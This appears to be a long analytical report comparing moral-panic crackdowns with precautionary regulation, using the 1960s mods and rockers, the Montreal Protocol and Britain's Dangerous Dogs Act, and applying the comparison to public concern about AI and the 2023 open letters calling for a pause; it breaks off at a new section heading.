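# Precautionary regulation and control-culture crackdowns as responses to concern about AI

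## Crackdowns and precaution: two ways authorities respond to public fear

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm about people or conduct that many see as a threat to society's values, when observers judge the alarm to be greater than the actual harm warrants. British sociologists brought the term into use around 1970, and they and later scholars have applied it mostly to fears about young people, drugs, sex and street crime. Such fears often end in a crackdown, in which police, courts or other institutions single out people or groups as wrongdoers and punish or exclude them. A separate body of work studies what the German sociologist Ulrich Beck called the risk society, a modern society preoccupied with hazards that its own industry and science produce, such as radiation and chemical pollution. Writers commonly link those hazards to precaution, which means acting against a possible serious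 harm before anyone has established its likelihood or cause, and to industry regulation, in which a public body enforces duties on companies, such as testing or disclosure.

Concern about artificial intelligence has led to both precautionary regulation and crackdowns. The European Union has imposed testing and disclosure requirements on companies that develop AI models, and universities have disciplined students they accuse of having chatbots write their essays. A company under a disclosure rule faces paperwork and perhaps a fine, while a student may lose a degree. Authorities can respond in either way to a real or an imaginary danger, so neither response shows whether the fear is justified.

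### Cohen's model of a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen built the standard account in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) from a single British case, the mods and rockers, two youth styles of the early 1960s. Mods rode scooters and dressed sharply, while rockers rode motorbikes and wore leather. Over the Easter weekend of 1964, members of both groups scuffled and broke things in the Essex resort of Clacton. Similar disturbances followed on bank holidays at Margate, Brighton, Hastings and other seaside towns until 1966. The damage was small. Brighton paid £2,000 in police overtime for the Whitsun holiday of 1964, which Cohen puts at four times the cost of the damage at Clacton.

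In the model, as the media scholar Chas Critcher (2008) describes it in *Moral Panic Analysis*, four sets of agents drive the process. The first is the mass media. Newspapers exaggerated what had happened at the resorts, predicted worse to come, and turned the words "mod" and "rocker", along with haircuts and scooters, into signs of menace. This coverage created the folk devil, the person or group seen as embodying the threat. Cohen describes folk devils as "visible reminders of what we should not be".

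Moral entrepreneurs are people who campaign for a new rule or for harsher enforcement of an old one. Cohen followed one of them, a hotel owner he calls Geoffrey Blake, in a resort he calls Beachside. After disturbances at Easter 1966, Blake advertised a public meeting. About four hundred people came, and the suggestion they liked best was a return to birching. The meeting set up a committee of about thirty members from the chamber of commerce, the hotel association, the taxi association and similar bodies. A deputation from the committee met privately with the mayor and the chief constable. Blake had commercial reasons (he spoke of £4,000 in lost bookings), but he also told Cohen that authority itself was under attack.

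The control culture consists of the institutions that react to deviance: the police, courts, and local and national politicians, along with their laws and procedures. Cohen took the term from the American sociologist Edwin Lemert, and it does not refer to the technical control of AI systems. The last group is the public, in whose name the others act. Critcher notes that Cohen found that people could both accept and doubt the basic media images. Their support for the police was less ambivalent. In a sample of 65 people in Brighton, 43 agreed with police methods, 13 wanted tougher ones, and nine called the police unfair or provocative.

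The model also includes a feedback loop, which Cohen adapted from the criminologist Leslie Wilkins. When a group breaks a norm, the authorities punish it. Cut off from conventional company, the group comes to see itself as more deviant and acts accordingly, and the authorities respond more harshly. Cohen did not think the loop inevitable, and Critcher says that such effects on the mods and rockers themselves proved difficult to demonstrate. The idea still distinguishes a panic about people from a warning about a physical hazard. Cohen borrowed the stages of his account (warning, impact, inventory, reaction) from research on floods and tornadoes, but he pointed out that the analogy fails because the reaction to deviance, unlike the reaction to a tornado, helps decide what counts as an offence and may produce more offences.

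### How control grows: diffusion, escalation, innovation

Cohen found that the control culture expanded along three lines.

Diffusion is the spread of responsibility to more agencies. Local police first dealt with the disturbances alone, then drew on neighbouring forces, then on Scotland Yard and the Home Office, and the matter reached Parliament. The Royal Air Force flew in police reinforcements. Motoring organisations warned of scooters massing on the coast roads, and railway police turned back "potential troublemakers" before they arrived. Local traders disliked the publicity, but they described the disturbances as a national problem because they knew the government would not act on a local one.

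Escalation is the growth in the scope and severity of the official response. Brighton spent £17,000 on police overtime for four bank holidays between Easter 1965 and Easter 1966, when it would normally have spent £4,000. Cohen traces the escalation to beliefs about what was happening. Officials who think they face a vicious group feel entitled to punish, while those who think the trouble will spread like a disease feel entitled to take what he calls "elaborate and excessive precautionary measures". Acting in advance is therefore not limited to environmental or industrial policy.

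Sentencing gives a rough measure of how harshly the authorities responded. Cohen's figures cover 46 cases at Margate after the Whitsun weekend of 1964. Forty involved threatening words or behaviour, three of these with an offensive weapon charge as well, and none involved damage to property. Magistrates imposed fines of £50 or £75 in 36 cases, and sent seven young people to detention centres (short, strict custody for young offenders) and one to prison. In the 40 cases covered at Hastings that August, magistrates sent 26 young people to detention centres and one to prison. The comparison is weak because different benches heard the cases and Cohen pieced the figures together from incomplete records, but they show a clear move from fines to custody within one summer.

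The courts also punished young defendants partly for what the crowd had done. The chairman of the Hastings bench said that some of the offences might not seem serious in themselves, but that they were part of a series that had ruined the holidays of thousands, and that he would sentence accordingly. At Margate, the magistrate George Simpson told the first defendant, a 22-year-old who had admitted threatening behaviour, that he was an example of "hordes of hooligans", and jailed him for three months. Newspapers printed Simpson's speech in full.

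Cohen uses "innovation" to mean that officials set aside limits that normally bind them or seek to have those limits changed. Southend police, for example, set aside their limits when they confiscated belts so that the owners had to hold up their trousers. At dawn on Whit Monday 1966, Brighton police placed "No Waiting" signs in front of legally parked cars, woke the people sleeping inside and told them to move on. Brighton magistrates also innovated at Easter 1965 by refusing bail as a matter of principle. Two juveniles spent eleven days in Lewes Prison before the court fined them £5 each for obstruction. Cohen knew of at least eighteen successful appeals against convictions or sentences, few of which the newspapers reported.

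Legislation followed. A drugs bill was already before Parliament, and Critcher records that it emerged stronger because of the mods and rockers, while ministers introduced a measure on criminal damage in direct response to them. The Drugs (Prevention of Misuse) Act 1964 penalised unauthorised possession of amphetamines, the pills the public associated with mods, and restricted their import. The Malicious Damage Act 1964 widened magistrates' powers in cases of property damage. According to Critcher, Cohen thought such measures were as much a ritual as a remedy.

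Even in a classic panic, much of what people demand never becomes law. Among 140 public statements after Margate that proposed a specific remedy, Cohen found that 28 per cent wanted more powers or equipment for the police and 14 per cent wanted corporal punishment. Others wanted work gangs or the confiscation of scooters. Birching was not brought back, and in October 1964 the Magistrates' Association voted 103 to 84 against a motion asking the Home Secretary for new punitive legislation against youth gangs.

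### When alarm counts as a panic

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, sociologists who wrote in 1994, offered a checklist in place of Cohen's sequence. Critcher gives their five criteria:

- Concern: worry about the behaviour of some group rises, and polls, press coverage or lobbying show it.
- Hostility: people come to regard the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing.
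- Disproportionality: the worry exceeds what the objective harm would warrant.
- Volatility: the panic erupts suddenly and subsides suddenly.

The criminologist David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the list leaves out moral soul-searching and the belief that the conduct is a symptom of some wider decline, both of which mattered to Cohen. Commentators who hold that belief keep saying "it's not just this".

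Disproportionality has been the most disputed criterion. To call a reaction excessive, an observer needs some measure of the harm, and critics ask whose measure that should be. In his introduction to the 2002 edition of his book, Cohen conceded that nobody can measure the emotional weight of a crime, but held that many claims can be checked in ordinary ways. If about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, then talk of a country "flooded" with them is out of proportion. This kind of check works for past events that can be counted, but works badly for hazards that have not yet occurred, which are the subject of much concern about AI. A classification of responses can omit the criterion, because arrests, fines and licences are observable whether or not the fear behind them was excessive.

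Public alarm is volatile, but the powers it creates may remain after it passes. Garland points to the American panic over drugs, which drove the growth of mass imprisonment. He also cites the political scientist James Morone, who argues that outcries over alcohol, the sex trade and drugs built up US federal enforcement that ordinary politics would never have produced. Because a crackdown can leave permanent public bodies behind, the existence of a new agency does not show that a government has chosen regulation over punishment.

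Hostility is the criterion that best indicates whom the authorities will pursue. Cohen argued in 2002 that a successful panic needs "a soft target, easily denounced, with little power". His example of a failed panic was the response to the racist murder of the black teenager Stephen Lawrence in London in 1993, after which an official inquiry found institutional racism in the police. The conditions for a panic seemed to be present, but the police made poor folk devils because they had the standing to deny or play down the charge, and newspapers that would help them. By the same reasoning, a large company would be hard, though not impossible, to cast as a folk devil.

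### Beck's risk society and Ungar's contrast

Beck published *Risk Society* in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and an English edition followed in 1992. He argued that industrial societies once quarrelled mainly over how to distribute wealth, and now quarrel increasingly over how to distribute the dangers that come with producing it. People often cannot perceive these dangers, such as radiation or traces of pesticide, without instruments, so they depend on experts to tell them they are in danger. The dangers cross borders and reach rich as well as poor. They also tend to arise from many activities at once, each of which complies with the rules that apply to it. Beck called the outcome organised irresponsibility, because no one can be held to account for dangers to which everyone contributes.

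A risk in this sense is a claim about the future, something between trust and disaster, and this changes what people argue about. Cohen observed in his 2002 introduction that when methods of assessment produce opposite results (one shows that a drug is safe, another that it is dangerous), people begin to argue about the methods, and then about the character and motives of those who use them.

In a 2001 article for the *British Journal of Sociology*, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar contrasted anxieties of this kind with moral panics. Allison Cavanagh (2007) explains his contrast, which centres on blame, in detail in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, a study of British fears about the internet. In a moral panic, people blame a stigmatised group. In a risk controversy, institutions and individuals pass blame to one another, a process Ungar calls "roulette dynamics", until it settles on the routine practices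 of corporate bodies rather than on deviant individuals.

Moral panics and risk controversies also differ in who makes the claims. In a moral panic, powerful people and officials tend to define the problem, and the public follows. Risk claims more often come from local groups and social movements that accuse the powerful, as in Ungar's example of nuclear power. A moral panic relies on accredited experts, whereas in a risk controversy experts contradict each other and the dispute may never be resolved. Ungar adds that it makes little sense to call alarm about a risk disproportionate, since there is no finished event to measure it against.

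Critcher also reports Ungar's view that moral panics were local and had apparently workable remedies, while the newer issues are global and lack definitive solutions. This point comes closest to discussing official responses, but it concerns whether a remedy is available more than what form it takes.

One could infer from Ungar's contrast between kinds of alarm that panics bring policing and risks bring precaution, but the contrast alone is not enough to attribute that claim to him. The inference has some logic. Police can make arrests when people blame a group of young men, but when people blame an ordinary manufacturing process, arrests seem beside the point, and a government that wants to act will look to the process. Critics, including Cavanagh and Sean Hier, also doubt that the two kinds of alarm stay separate.

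Cohen drew the line in a different place. He thought the British scares over mad cow disease and foot and mouth disease fell just outside *moral* panics, because people treated the risk mainly as a technical matter. He wrote that the distinction between such scares and moral panics will fade once the public comes to see taking a risk as morally irresponsible. He mentioned that this had happened with AIDS, when a disease with an organic cause became an occasion for blaming homosexual men. On this account, a hazard can move from one category to the other as people change their minds about who is at fault.

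### The precautionary principle

Precaution became a named principle in West German environmental policy in the 1970s and spread from there into international agreements. Its many versions share a four-part structure, which the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin set out in 1999: if there is a threat, which is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. The versions differ in how serious the threat must be, how much evidence is needed, what kind of action follows, and whether that action is required or only permitted.

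The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It provides that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not specify which measures to take, and a government that weighed the costs and did little could still claim to have followed it.

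The strong form requires action and shifts the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in the United States in 1998, calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also says that those who propose the activity should bear the burden of proof. Medicine licensing works in roughly this way, since a company may not sell a new drug until it has persuaded a regulator that the drug works and is acceptably safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form would forbid every option, because inaction and regulation also carry risks.

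The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of precaution that worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there, which would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, larger than any model had predicted. Researchers still disagreed about the cause when twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. About two weeks later, scientists announced that aircraft measurements over Antarctica tied the loss to chlorine.

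The treaty required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not avoid the limits by importing CFCs. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. Members had to report their figures every year, stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and review the controls against new science at least every four years from 1990. Later agreements turned the cuts into a phase-out. This was fairly mild precaution, close to the weak form, because governments acted on a well-supported but incomplete hypothesis, began with a partial cut, and did not make producers prove that CFCs were harmless.

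### Five questions for classifying a response

Labels such as "panic" and "precaution" imply a judgment about a response, so this report uses its own five questions about what a response does and whom it affects, plus a check.

1. *Who bears the duty or the penalty?* It may be an individual, a group, a company, a whole industry or a government. The party that politicians denounce in speeches may be a different one from the party that pays.
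2. *Does the measure apply before or after harm?* A safety test comes before; a prosecution for injury comes after.
3. *What is the instrument?* Offences, arrests and exclusions belong on one side. Standards, tests, disclosures and licences belong on the other.
4. *Who enforces it?* Police and criminal courts work differently from a specialist regulator, and a school or employer acts with fewer procedural safeguards than a court.
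5. *Is the ground a broken norm or an uncertain hazard?* This asks what the authority gives as its reason, and takes no position on whether the reason is good.

The test is whether a measure binds anyone, and both examples include one that did not. In 1966 councillors in a resort that Cohen calls Seatown voted, by about forty to ten, to urge the government to put convicted mods and rockers to forced work. The motion made headlines but obliged nobody to act. Two years before the Montreal Protocol, governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limit on any chemical.

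| Question | Mods and rockers, 1964–66 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears it? | Young individuals; at times their parents | Member states and, through national law, makers and importers of CFCs |
| Before or after harm? | Mostly after an alleged offence, with searches and removals beforehand | Before most of the expected harm |
| Instrument | Arrest, fine, custody, removal from town | Ceilings on production and consumption, trade limits, annual reports |
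| Enforcer | Police and magistrates | National agencies, with trade restrictions against outsiders |
| Ground | Breach of public order | Possible destruction of the ozone layer |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes |

Timing does not cleanly separate the two cases. Brighton police searched, moved on and expelled young people who had done nothing yet, because of their clothes and haircuts. The reasoning also had something in common with the weak precautionary principle. Blake told Cohen that proper research into the causes of hooliganism might take ten years and asked what use that was to the town now. An argument for acting before the evidence is available can support a police cordon as easily as a limit on chemicals, so an answer of "before" to the second question means little without answers to the first and third.

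The fifth question also needs care, because a single measure can have two grounds. In 1964 amphetamines were both a health hazard of uncertain size and a mark of a disreputable youth style, and the Drugs Act addressed both concerns. Its penalty for possession affected young people carrying pills, while its restriction on imports affected traders.

A response can also change character over time. Rules for an industry need penalties to back them, and those penalties may fall on individuals. By the mid-1990s, limits on CFCs had made the gases scarce and expensive in the United States. Smugglers were bringing them in through Miami and other ports, and federal prosecutors were sending some of the smugglers to prison. The treaty had placed duties on states and, through them, on chemical companies, but a decade later part of its enforcement looked like ordinary criminal justice. The questions therefore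 apply to one measure at a time, as of a stated date, and a measure whose answers fall in both columns is classified as "mixed".

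## Does the type of fear decide the type of response?

Cases from before the debate about AI only weakly support the idea that moral panics lead to policing and fears of technological hazard lead to precaution. If the idea were right, an observer could tell the type of fear from what the authorities did. British alarm about the early internet is a useful first test because it concerned both a new technology and a hated type of offender.

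### British press fears about the internet

Between 1995 and 2000, British newspapers warned that the internet would expose children to pornography and paedophiles, create addicts, weaken communities and teach people to make bombs. Cavanagh used this coverage to test Ungar's contrast between panics and risks, one criterion at a time. She quotes articles instead of counting a defined sample, and some of her quotations date from 2002 to 2004. Her evidence can therefore show that the two patterns occurred together, but not how common either was.

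The coverage fitted both sides of the contrast on blame. The paedophile who lurks in chatrooms was an obvious folk devil, but in August 1996 the *Observer* named two people in the internet business as "key links in the international paedophile chain". One was a director of a company that provided access to illegal photographs, and the other provided a service that let people supply such material without fear of detection. Four days later the *Telegraph* blamed the Dutch and Swedish governments. Cavanagh argues that demonising the offender and blaming the companies reinforced each other. Newspapers portrayed the paedophile as ill, almost a force of nature, so responsibility passed to those who had failed to stop him.

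The source of the claims changed over time. Journalists raised the alarm first, and government and police spokespeople were then prominent until early 1997, as Ungar would expect in a moral panic. Pressure groups became more important later. In the summer of 2000 the *News of the World* drew on public support for a law that would make police reveal the names of convicted paedophiles living in the community. The press now portrayed some of the people who had made the early claims as deluded or incompetent, which is how officials are usually portrayed in a risk controversy.

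Cavanagh found the same mixture in the kinds of knowledge people offered. Church and child-welfare spokespeople appeared beside programmers and academics, and each side spoke about the other's subject. Articles combined statistics on children's use of chatrooms with lurid language about paedophilia. The last criterion, disproportion, depends on whether the harm has already happened. Newspapers wrote about the internet as something still to come, but the panic over mods and rockers also included predictions of worse to come, so such predictions do not distinguish a risk from a panic.

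Cavanagh concludes that panic and risk are two ways of framing an anxiety, not two separate kinds of anxiety. She says less about official action, but there too a single fear led to both arrests and new work for internet companies. Police made arrests for new internet crimes, and she cites the historian Philip Jenkins on how wiretaps and entrapment came to seem legitimate in the hunt for people who distributed child pornography. In 1996 British internet companies, under pressure from the police, set up the Internet Watch Foundation to take reports of illegal images and have them removed.

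### Hier's argument that risk becomes moral

Ungar thought that newer anxieties were displacing moral panics. In a 2003 reply, the sociologist Sean Hier argued, as Cavanagh reports it, that technical and moral knowledge were mixing, so that people increasingly treated risks as moral matters. According to Critcher, Hier expected a society preoccupied with risk to produce more moral panics.

Hier's other work offers a mechanism. Rohloff and Wright (2010), in *Moral Panic and Social Theory*, explain it with his example of drinking and driving. Public campaigns encourage each person to manage a risk by drinking responsibly. They rely on the idea of an irresponsible person, the drunk driver, who is usually an abstraction. In a panic, identifiable people take the place of that abstraction, and the authorities act against them on everyone else's behalf. Smoczyński (2016), in *Mapping New Research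 Directions in the Sociology of Moral Panic*, describes such episodes as failures of routine moral regulation, in which coercion replaces advice. If Hier is right, precaution can prepare the way for a crackdown, because each new rule of prudent conduct also defines a new group of irresponsible people whom others can blame.

Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, reports Ungar's complaint that researchers rarely have direct signs of public involvement, such as protests or boycotts, and use press coverage or legislation instead. These are only indirect evidence of public concern. Cavanagh's articles therefore show that newspapers mixed the two frames, but not what their readers feared. Hier is suspicious of the complaint unless it comes with a theory of how media and audiences affect each other. It still applies strongly to attempts to infer a fear from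 an official response, because a statute is the kind of substitute Ungar distrusted.

Hier's argument may also be too broad. Rohloff and Wright report Critcher's objection that it could cover almost any topic. In *Widening the Focus* (2009), Critcher explored moral order, social control and self-regulation as three dimensions for telling issues apart. Ungar's contrast could similarly hold as a description of two ends of a scale, even with mixed cases in the middle. People have hardly anyone to condemn for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, whereas in a case of child abuse they can immediately condemn the offender.

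The power of the people blamed may explain the apparent link between the type of fear and the type of response. Many people blamed greedy bankers for the financial crisis of 2008, but sociologists disagree about whether a moral panic followed. David, Rohloff and colleagues report in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that Chris Jenks counts bankers among the new folk devils, while Critcher thinks they are too much a part of the established order to stay in that role for long. If Critcher is right, bankers could escape a crackdown even if the public was justifiably angry with them. The use of rules for banks instead of a crackdown would then reflect the bankers' standing as much as the public's state of mind.

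### Britain's ban on dangerous dogs

On 18 May 1991 a pit bull terrier mauled a six-year-old girl, Rukhsana Khan. The Dangerous Dogs Bill passed the House of Commons in one day that June. Allcock and Campbell describe the resulting Act in *The UK Dangerous Dogs Act*. Section 1 banned the breeding, sale, gift or exchange of four types of dog: the pit bull terrier, the Japanese Tosa, the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. Owners could keep a dog they already had if they registered it as exempt and kept it muzzled and on a lead in public. Section 3 made it an offence to let a dog of any breed be dangerously out of control in a public place. At first the courts had to order any dog involved in a Section 1 offence to be destroyed, even if it had hurt no one. A 1997 amendment let them spare a dog they judged safe.

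The government had rejected a breed ban two years earlier. Lawson (2019), in *Dogs and the Criminology of Control*, quotes the Home Office minister Douglas Hogg, who in June 1989 called the proposal "manifest nonsense" and said that dogs of many breeds could be dangerous. Lawson is a lobbyist for the animal charity the RSPCA, which partly funded her research and opposes the ban, though it supported one at the time. Her account of the reversal rests largely on parliamentary records and the memoirs of Kenneth Baker, the Home Secretary who introduced the bill. She found no robust scientific evidence behind the change. John Major's new government was weak in the polls, and Labour MPs had tabled a motion calling for the destruction of fighting breeds four days before the attack on Khan. Opinion polls showed support for both a ban and a register of all dogs, but ministers refused to create the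 register.

Baker wrote frankly in his memoirs about his decision to target pit bulls. He acknowledged that Alsatians and other domestic breeds accounted for the largest number of reported attacks, though he thought pit bulls caused far worse injuries. He wrote that putting Rottweilers, Dobermans and Alsatians in the same category as pit bulls would have infuriated the "green welly" brigade, meaning well-off country people. He added that pit bull owners had helped his case by appearing on television with tattoos and earrings.

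Scholars disagree about what kind of response this was. Hallsworth (2011) treats the ban as the result of a moral panic and writes that the dogs were criminalised. In *Explaining risk regulation regimes*, Hood, Rothstein and colleagues (1999) compared dangerous dogs with radon in homes, pesticide residues in food and water, and benzene in the air. They asked whether the state did only the feasible minimum in each case. According to Lawson's summary, most British dog control fitted that description, but the breed ban went further and better fitted the idea that governments follow public opinion.

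In *Assessing the Dangerous Dogs Act*, three of the same scholars, Baldwin, Hood and Rothstein (2000), then applied to the Act the methods that the government's Better Regulation Task Force had developed for judging regulatory laws. The Act already had a dreadful reputation. Lawson cites their count of 35 editorials in the *Daily Telegraph* and *Sunday Telegraph* between 1991 and 1998 that held it up as a model of bad regulation. But according to Spark (2023), in *Striking the balance*, they suggested that the Act, though it began in alarm, was not the universal failure as a regulatory law that people often made it out to be.

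It is doubtful that the ban made people safer. Allcock and Campbell cite a 1996 study at a Scottish accident and emergency department, which found that dog bites did not fall after the Act and that Alsatians and mongrels were the most common biters. Counting bites at one hospital is a weak test of a law aimed at rare and severe attacks, but supporters of the ban have not produced strong evidence either. The government nevertheless extended the ban to the American Bully XL. Weir writes in *Dangerous Dogs* that the breed was added to the list on 31 December 2023, and describes that decision, too, as a reaction to events.

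The Act is best classed as mixed. It resembles precaution in that it imposed duties before any harm occurred, created a register and identified a source of danger. But the duties fell mainly on individual owners, and police and criminal courts enforced them. Because the Act did not regulate an industry, it only partly supports the claim that panics can produce regulation. It does show that public alarm about a disreputable group can produce a measure that targets a hazard.

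The fear did not determine the details of the response either. Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies*, compared dog policies in several western European states, focusing on Germany and the United Kingdom. They found that, in the right political conditions, a single dog bite could force ministers to act, but national institutions still influenced what they did.

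### Precaution directed at people

Section 5 of the Dangerous Dogs Act also reverses the burden of proof, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do. An officer may seize a dog that appears to be of a banned type, and the court presumes that it is one unless the accused shows otherwise. Allcock and Campbell describe a 1993 case in which one police officer testified that a dog had traits similar to a pit bull's. The owner could not prove the contrary, and the dog was destroyed. Medicine licensing also puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to go ahead, but a mistaken refusal there costs a company sales and may deprive patients of a useful drug. In a criminal court, reversing the burden weakens a defendant's protection against a false accusation.

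The Canadian criminologist Richard Ericson thought this weakening had become general. In *Crime in an Insecure World* (2007) he described what he called counter-law, meaning law and surveillance that remove the safeguards of ordinary criminal law because those safeguards get in the way of preventing harm. In one form, legislators pass new laws, or officials find new uses for old ones, that lower the standard of proof or avoid a trial. In the other, authorities build surveillance systems that gather information on people without the grounds for suspicion that police would normally need. Ericson traced both to precautionary reasoning, in which officials who cannot calculate how likely a catastrophe is treat that uncertainty as a reason to act on suspicion rather than proof.

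Lucia Zedner, a scholar of criminal justice at Oxford, described a related change in the same year in "Pre-crime and post-criminology?" Criminal justice traditionally acts after a crime, through investigation, trial and punishment. Zedner took the term "pre-crime" from a Philip K. Dick story about police who arrest future murderers, and used it for measures meant to prevent a wrong that may never occur. Under such measures, risk assessment and surveillance matter more than evidence about a past event.

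Control orders, which Zedner examined in a separate article, show how this worked in practice. The UK's Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 allowed the Home Secretary to impose restrictions on a person if there were reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in terrorism and the restrictions seemed necessary to protect the public. An order could include an electronic tag, a long curfew, and limits on visitors and on phone and internet use. The person did not need to have been convicted, or even charged, but breaking the order was a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that eighteen-hour curfews amounted to unlawful detention. Ministers placed 52 people under control orders before Parliament replaced the system in 2011.

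A person under a control order was suspected of past involvement in terrorism, so the case is less purely preventive than the arrest of Dick's future murderers. Preventive powers are also old. English magistrates have been able to bind people over to keep the peace since the fourteenth century, and the jurist William Blackstone defended the practice in the eighteenth. Ericson and Zedner chose examples such as terrorism and anti-social behaviour, where the suspected danger is a person, and they do not show that precaution usually leads to policing. The Montreal Protocol, for example, did not begin with policing. Their work does establish that precautionary reasoning is not inherently limited to products and factories, and that it can justify a curfew if officials believe the uncertain hazard is a person.

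### Inferring the fear from the response

The investor Marc Andreessen and others have called fear of AI a moral panic. One could object that moral panics end in arrests, whereas governments have responded to fear of AI by writing rules for developers.

1. Moral panics lead authorities to punish deviant people, while fears of technological hazard lead them to take precautions.
2. Authorities have responded to concern about AI with precautions.
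3. Concern about AI is therefore a fear of technological hazard and not a moral panic.
4. It is therefore reasonable, or at least not exaggerated.

The third step follows with certainty only if the first means that moral panics *never* lead to precaution. The Dangerous Dogs Act makes that hard to maintain. A defender could instead claim that precaution is more common after a fear of hazard than after a panic. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of technological fears led to precautionary rules and 40 per cent of moral panics did. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would, on seeing such rules, consider a technological fear twice as likely as a moral panic. That is some evidence, but far from proof, and nobody in this dispute has supplied the real percentages.

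Existing case studies are a poor guide to how often moral panics lead to crackdowns. Critcher lists the seven main subjects of moral panic research as AIDS, child abuse, drugs, immigration, media violence, street crime and youth deviance. Several of these are already police matters, so a tally of published panics would include many crackdowns simply because of what researchers chose to study.

The second step of the argument depends on which responses one counts. Concern about AI includes worries about students cheating as well as about catastrophic accidents, and a list of laws on AI developers would leave out everything that universities have done to students. At most, the argument could show something about the particular fear behind a particular measure. Even that is difficult when ministers had electoral reasons for acting, as they did with the dogs.

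The argument is circular if it defines the fear by the response. Someone might call a fear technological because it led to standards and tests, and then cite them as proof that it was. A definition of moral panic can create the same circularity less visibly. According to David and colleagues, Critcher would confine the term to cases in which elites strengthen their control by scapegoating outsiders. Under that definition, a fear directed at wealthy AI companies could hardly ever be a moral panic, however wild it was, because the companies are powerful.

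The fourth step is the weakest. Judging whether a fear is proportionate means comparing it with the danger, and the form of a government's response measures neither. In the dog case, for example, Hogg and Baker served in successive governments of the same party, and Lawson found no obvious change in the pattern of dog attacks between the refusal of 1989 and the ban of 1991. If the danger was much the same, at least one of the two responses was a bad guide to it.

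A crackdown is equally weak evidence of whether a danger is real. Garland notes that the problems behind moral panics may be serious, trivial or imaginary. He contrasts street robbery, which was real, with the British scare of the early 1990s over satanic ritual abuse of children, which seems to have been a complete delusion. The authorities acted in both cases. We therefore can't infer that fear of a protest was baseless because a protester was arrested, or that fear of a product was sound because the product was safety tested.

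Ungar's contrast does not help anyone reach the fourth step. If he is right that "disproportionate" is the wrong word for alarm about a risk, anyone who counts AI among the risks must give up "proportionate" too. If he is wrong, and people can roughly assess some future dangers, they need evidence about those dangers to do it. Either way, the existence of a licensing rule or an audit does not settle whether concern about AI is proportionate.

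The label "moral panic" is also less conclusive than Andreessen's use of it suggests. Garland observes that people now routinely call a reaction a moral panic in public argument to deflate an opponent. Rohloff and Wright complain that calling a reaction a "panic" presupposes that it is misguided. Cohen came to think that there could be "good" moral panics, in which the concern was legitimate, such as those about corporate crime or environmental damage. Critcher would consider that a contradiction in terms. But on Cohen's later view, a critic who proved that fear of AI was a moral panic would still have to show that it was mistaken.

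The form of a response is better evidence about blame than about fear. It shows whom an authority holds responsible, what it thinks it can control, and how much it protects people who may be wrongly accused. But it reflects what officials decided, which may differ from what the public wanted, as when ministers refused to create a register of all dogs.

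## Open letters calling for a pause or a ban on superintelligence

Since March 2023, AI researchers, company staff and public figures have signed open letters about advanced AI. Their demands have grown from a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence, which in these texts usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. In 2026 a bill in the United States Congress added prison terms. The letters are not legally binding, but they record whom the signatories blame and what they want done.

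### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023), organised the first letter in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

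During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols under independent audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That phrase, which protects the accused in a criminal trial, would here put the burden of proof on the developer, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do. The letter set a minimum of six months but gave no test for ending the pause and assigned nobody to decide whether the protocols were good enough. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

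The signatories mainly blamed competition. They wrote that labs were in an "out-of-control race" and that "unelected tech leaders" should not be making decisions about AI. They accused no company or executive by name, and mentioned OpenAI only to agree with its statement that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power for new models. The signatories said that point had come.

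More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the first day of press coverage, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. No leading lab paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Three years later, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quoted the letter's fallback demand for a government moratorium to support a different moratorium, on data centres.

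In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement contained no specific proposal and did not address or blame anyone, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could sign it alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September, but agreeing with the statement did not commit a government to any action.

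### From a pause to a prohibition

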